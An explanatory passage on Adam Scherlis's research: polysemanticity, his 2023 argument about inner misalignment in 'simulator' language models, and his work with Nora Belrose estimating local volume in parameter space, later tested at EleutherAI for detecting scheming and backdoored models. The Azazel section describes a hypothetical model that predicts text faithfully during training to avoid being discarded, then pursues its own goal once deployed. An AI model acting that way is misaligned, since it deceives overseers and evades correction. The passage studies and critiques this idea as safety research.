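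The two explanations are compatible, since a network could contain both kinds of polysemantic neuron, but the two kinds are difficult to tell apart. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that finding polysemantic neurons does not prove superposition, and that sparse autoencoders and similar methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises a problem with the measurements. A neuron that responds to both river banks and high-street banks may be responding to the word "bank", in which case counting its meanings would overstate how many unrelated features it mixes. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from limited capacity and how much from other causes.

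## What has Scherlis researched and argued since the 2022 paper?

In early 2023 Scherlis joined a debate about whether language models could have hidden goals. *EA and LW Forum Weekly Summary 30th Jan 5th Feb 2023*, a digest of posts on two online forums, lists *Inner Misalignment in "Simulator" LLMs* under his name. In the post, he replies to Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and had recently described language models as simulators.

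### Simulators and characters

A language model learns to predict how a text will continue, so it can write in the voice of almost any author or character. In Alexander's view, a chatbot is still such a simulator, trained further on human ratings to play one character, a helpful assistant. Alexander argued that the simulator isn't an agent with goals, and thought the danger came mainly from the characters it might play.

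Scherlis broadly accepted the description but didn't find it reassuring. He argued that the character and the simulator can each fail at both outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment fails when a system does well at the task people set, but the task wasn't quite what they wanted. Inner alignment fails when a system does the task during training for reasons of its own and later stops.

| | Character | Simulator |
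|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Trainers reward answers that look truthful to a contractor in a hurry. They wanted an honest assistant and get a sycophant. | Someone asks how to solve world hunger. The model has only learned to continue text, so it adds twenty more hard questions. |
| Inner alignment | A prompt introduces "Joe", who has answered every question correctly. The model infers that Joe is a schemer earning people's trust, and writes what a schemer would write. | The model predicts text well only because something inside it has another goal and is waiting for training to end. |

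Scherlis illustrates the simulator's inner alignment problem by treating training as a search for any computer program that predicts text well. One such program simulates a demon called Azazel, tells him he is inside a language model, and outputs whatever he chooses. Azazel wants ten trillion paperclips. During training he predicts text as accurately as he can so that the search doesn't discard the program, and the model plays its helpful assistant as usual. Once people rely on the model for important decisions, Azazel works out from the prompts that training is over and starts writing whatever will turn the economy into a paperclip factory.

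Scherlis thought the problem was mostly theoretical so far, but worried about it most because it might give few warning signs. A careful observer can spot sycophancy in the training data, but Azazel's predictions would look like an honest predictor's until it was too late. A similar fear had motivated Redwood's adversarial training project. Choosing a good character makes it easier to express what people want as a text-prediction problem, but in Scherlis's view it doesn't address why the model predicts text. When the weekly digest summarised only the two character problems, Scherlis commented that it had made the mistake the post was meant to correct.

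Several readers doubted that training would find Azazel. One pointed out that a program that just predicts text is almost certainly simpler than one that simulates a genius who wants something else and decides to predict text. Scherlis had assumed that the search favours simple programs, and he asserted in a footnote that a demon who wants paperclips is simpler to specify than an angel who wants to help. That comparison leaves out the plain predictor, so it doesn't answer the objection. Another reader objected that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains a network, doesn't work by sampling random programs and keeping those with low loss. A third gave a 75% chance that training has no natural tendency to produce goal-directed agents inside GPT-like models that haven't been fine-tuned. But one commenter expected much more powerful simulators to need some kind of general-purpose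 search, which would bring the danger back, though perhaps only with a different architecture.

By 2026 advocates of the simulator view could cite experiments, many by teams led by Owain Evans. In work on "emergent misalignment", training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour made it behave badly in unrelated ways, which makes sense if the training changes the character the model plays. This supports the part of Alexander's view that Scherlis had accepted, but it is weak evidence about whether a simulator could have a goal of its own.

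Scherlis also published exploratory notes on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, dating from December 2021, when Scherlis was already working at Redwood. The smallest GPT-2 represents each of 50,257 tokens (words and fragments of words) as a list of 768 numbers, and Scherlis wanted to see how much could be learned from these lists alone. One of the 768 positions tracked how common a token is, and many layers amplified it. Tokens that begin with a space formed one cluster, and the rest formed another. Scherlis also found a crowded spot full of odd fragments, including scraps of web-page code, and guessed that the model put useless tokens there.

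### The chance of finding a network at random

The objection about random programs raises the question of how much training differs from random sampling, which researchers can partly measure. Scherlis worked on this at EleutherAI with Nora Belrose, who leads interpretability research there.

Many settings of a large network's parameters fit the training data equally well, but some would do badly on new data. Training usually finds one that does well. According to the volume hypothesis, this is because networks that generalise well fill much more of parameter space than those that don't. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) cite earlier experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until a network happened to fit the training data. On very simple tasks, these networks generalised much as trained ones do.

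In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that training favours one network over another of equal loss only as far as the random starting distribution does. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false. Within a single valley of the loss landscape, gradient descent squeezes networks together much faster along steep directions than along gentle ones, which distorts the proportions. They find the idea more plausible as a claim about which valley training ends up in. For two regions A and B that both fit the training data, they split the odds into two terms:

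log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] + log [density in A / density in B]

Density here means how much more likely training is than random initialisation to land on an average point in the region. A modest version of the hypothesis requires only that the volume term be larger than the density term, but testing even this requires a way to measure volume.

Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network, the anchor, and find how far its parameters can move before its behaviour changes noticeably. They quantify the change with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over test inputs. They usually set the limit at 0.01 nats (a nat is a unit of information). The neighbourhood contains every point that can be reached from the anchor in a straight line without crossing the limit. Its local volume is the probability that a network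 falls inside it when all its parameters are drawn at random from the bell curve used to set their starting values.

The bell curve matters because the ordinary volume is often infinite. One test set consists of handwritten digits in which several pixels are never used, so the parameters for those pixels could take any value without affecting the result. The bell curve makes very large values improbable, which keeps the total finite.

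To measure a neighbourhood, the researchers pick a random direction and search along it for the distance r at which the behaviour crosses the limit. For a network with n parameters, the ordinary volume is proportional to the average of r^n over all directions, just as the area of a circle depends on r² and the volume of a ball on r³. The bell-curve version replaces r^n with an integral along each direction.

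This simple method gives answers that are too small, typically by millions of orders of magnitude. A few very long directions account for most of the volume, and random sampling almost never finds them. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, a forum post with the same title as the paper, compares the neighbourhood to a big, flat pancake. A random direction in a space with many dimensions mixes long and short axes, and the short ones largely determine where it meets the neighbourhood's edge.

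Suppose a neighbourhood has 4,810 dimensions, and reaches 1 unit from the centre along half of its axes and 10 units along the rest. Nearly every random direction from the centre meets the edge at about 1.4 units, but a ball with the same volume would have a radius of about 3.2 units. The ratio between these distances is raised to the power of 4,810 when calculating volume, so an estimate based on random directions would be about 1,700 orders of magnitude too small.

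Taking more samples hardly helps, because nearly all of them underestimate the volume by a similar amount. The formula is right on average, but only because of directions so rare that nobody would ever sample one. Large overestimates are practically impossible, since the chance of overestimating the volume by 100 orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^100. When two versions of the method disagree, the larger estimate is therefore the better one.

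Scherlis and Belrose improved the estimate by sampling the flatter directions more often and then correcting for this. Their method, which they call preconditioning, amounts to reshaping the space so that the neighbourhood becomes rounder but keeps its volume. If the neighbourhood were a perfect ellipsoid and the reshaping exactly right, a single measurement would give the true volume.

Finding the flat directions requires information about curvature, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. The popular training algorithm Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each parameter, which serves as a rough guide. On the smallest network, this worked about as well as calculating the curvature along each parameter's axis, and much better than no preconditioning. The full table of curvatures should in theory be the best guide, but it barely helped. Scherlis and Belrose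 suspected a form of overfitting but couldn't fully explain the result.

### What the measurements showed

They tested the method on a 4,810-parameter network that reads handwritten digits, a 3.4-million-parameter image classifier from the ConvNeXt family, and Pythia 31M, a small language model. For Pythia, they estimated the odds of randomly drawing a network that behaves the same to within 0.01 nats at about 1 in 10^(3.6×10^8), a number with 360 million zeros. That is roughly twelve zeros per parameter, so the figure is extreme largely because the network has so many parameters. The true odds could be much better, since the method tends to underestimate volumes.

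The negative logarithm of the local volume can also be read as a measure of complexity, because a behaviour that is less likely to arise by chance takes more information to specify. Volume should therefore shrink as a network learns. Pythia's local volume fell rapidly early in training, then declined smoothly at a roughly exponential rate.

To compare good and bad generalisation, Scherlis and Belrose used a method from earlier work to "poison" the image classifier. They trained it on the ordinary images while an extra term in its loss rewarded poor performance on a separate set. The poisoned network fitted the training data but generalised worse than the normal one, and its local volume was smaller, as they had predicted. The difference in volume appeared even on clean training images, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably.

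For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only at around step 30,000, when the gap in their performance on new images widened. The researchers think the poison had slowed the network's learning until then. A large volume is therefore a good sign only when comparing networks that have already learned the training data.

These results fit the volume hypothesis but are a limited test of it. The researchers changed the poisoned network's loss to make it generalise badly, and the comparison doesn't show that ordinary training avoids such networks because they are rare. Scherlis and Belrose also don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes, though they take the sensible trends as a sign that the two at least correlate. They say more research is needed to confirm or refute any particular version of the hypothesis.

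Commenters on the forum post compared the method with singular learning theory, an established mathematical approach to the complexity of networks, which studies how quickly the volume shrinks as the limit on behaviour tightens. One commenter argued that this rate matters much more than the absolute size, because with unlimited data a region with more dimensions always outweighs one with fewer. In reply, someone questioned whether this holds with realistic amounts of data, where a much larger radius might make up for a missing dimension. The researchers' method is faster, needing only tens or hundreds of runs of the network for a decent estimate, but it tends to overestimate complexity.

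A more direct test would measure the volume of all the starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour, since this is almost exactly the probability that training produces it. Scherlis and Belrose suggested that this might be possible using their previous paper, *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024), which calculated how a small change to each starting parameter of a 4,810-parameter network alters every parameter at the end of training. Training magnified changes along about 500 directions, shrank them along about 750, and left them almost unchanged along roughly 3,000 others, which the paper calls the bulk. Moving the trained network along bulk directions had virtually no effect on its answers to ordinary test images, but it did affect its answers to random noise. When the researchers confined training to the bulk, the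 network couldn't learn unless they allowed it around 4,000 dimensions, whereas about 300 of the directions in which training shrinks changes were enough. The bulk was similar for different random starting points and even for shuffled labels, but it almost disappeared when the training images were noise, so it seems to come mainly from the structure of the images. The calculation needs so much computing power that, for a network with 61,706 parameters, just finding how much training stretches or shrinks each direction took hundreds of CPU-days.

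### A search for hidden goals

Scherlis and Belrose hoped that local volume might eventually help to detect backdoors, scheming and other hidden unwanted behaviour. A scheming model, of which Azazel would be an extreme case, has to do extra reasoning about whether behaving well serves its ulterior motive. If that reasoning makes the model more complex, its local volume should be smaller, even when its answers look normal.

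EleutherAI tested this later in 2025, with poor results. The first test used POSER, a benchmark that includes models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Earlier work had found that adding random noise to a model's internal activity worked well for telling these models from aligned ones, and EleutherAI found the same. Adding noise to the parameters, which is roughly how the local volume method works, was only moderately effective. On average, this noise changed the misaligned models slightly less than the aligned ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

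The second test was to pick out individual inputs on which a model was behaving abnormally. Treating small local volumes as suspicious scored 0.38, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A more elaborate version that compared the distances to the edge in a fixed set of directions scored 0.57. The best method based on the model's internal activity scored 0.76.

EleutherAI had also gotten negative results when it used local volume to study which kinds of solution networks tend to learn, and it had no plans to continue this work. It blamed the difficulty of interpreting parameters and turned to studying how changes in the training data affect a model. A more accurate estimator might do better, but this one's main practical advantage was speed, and the fast version didn't work well enough to be useful.

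According to the original local volume paper's contribution statement, Scherlis came up with the main ideas, wrote the code, ran all the experiments, analysed the data and did much of the writing. Belrose proposed measuring behaviour by KL divergence, saw the connection with description length, and suggested presenting the result as the chance of sampling a trained network at random. A grant from Open Philanthropy supported them both.

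That paper, from January 2025, is the last dated record of Scherlis at EleutherAI. In December 2026 EleutherAI's *Staff* page listed Belrose, David Johnston and Gonçalo Paulo as the interpretability team and did not mention Scherlis. There is no record of when Scherlis left or for what.
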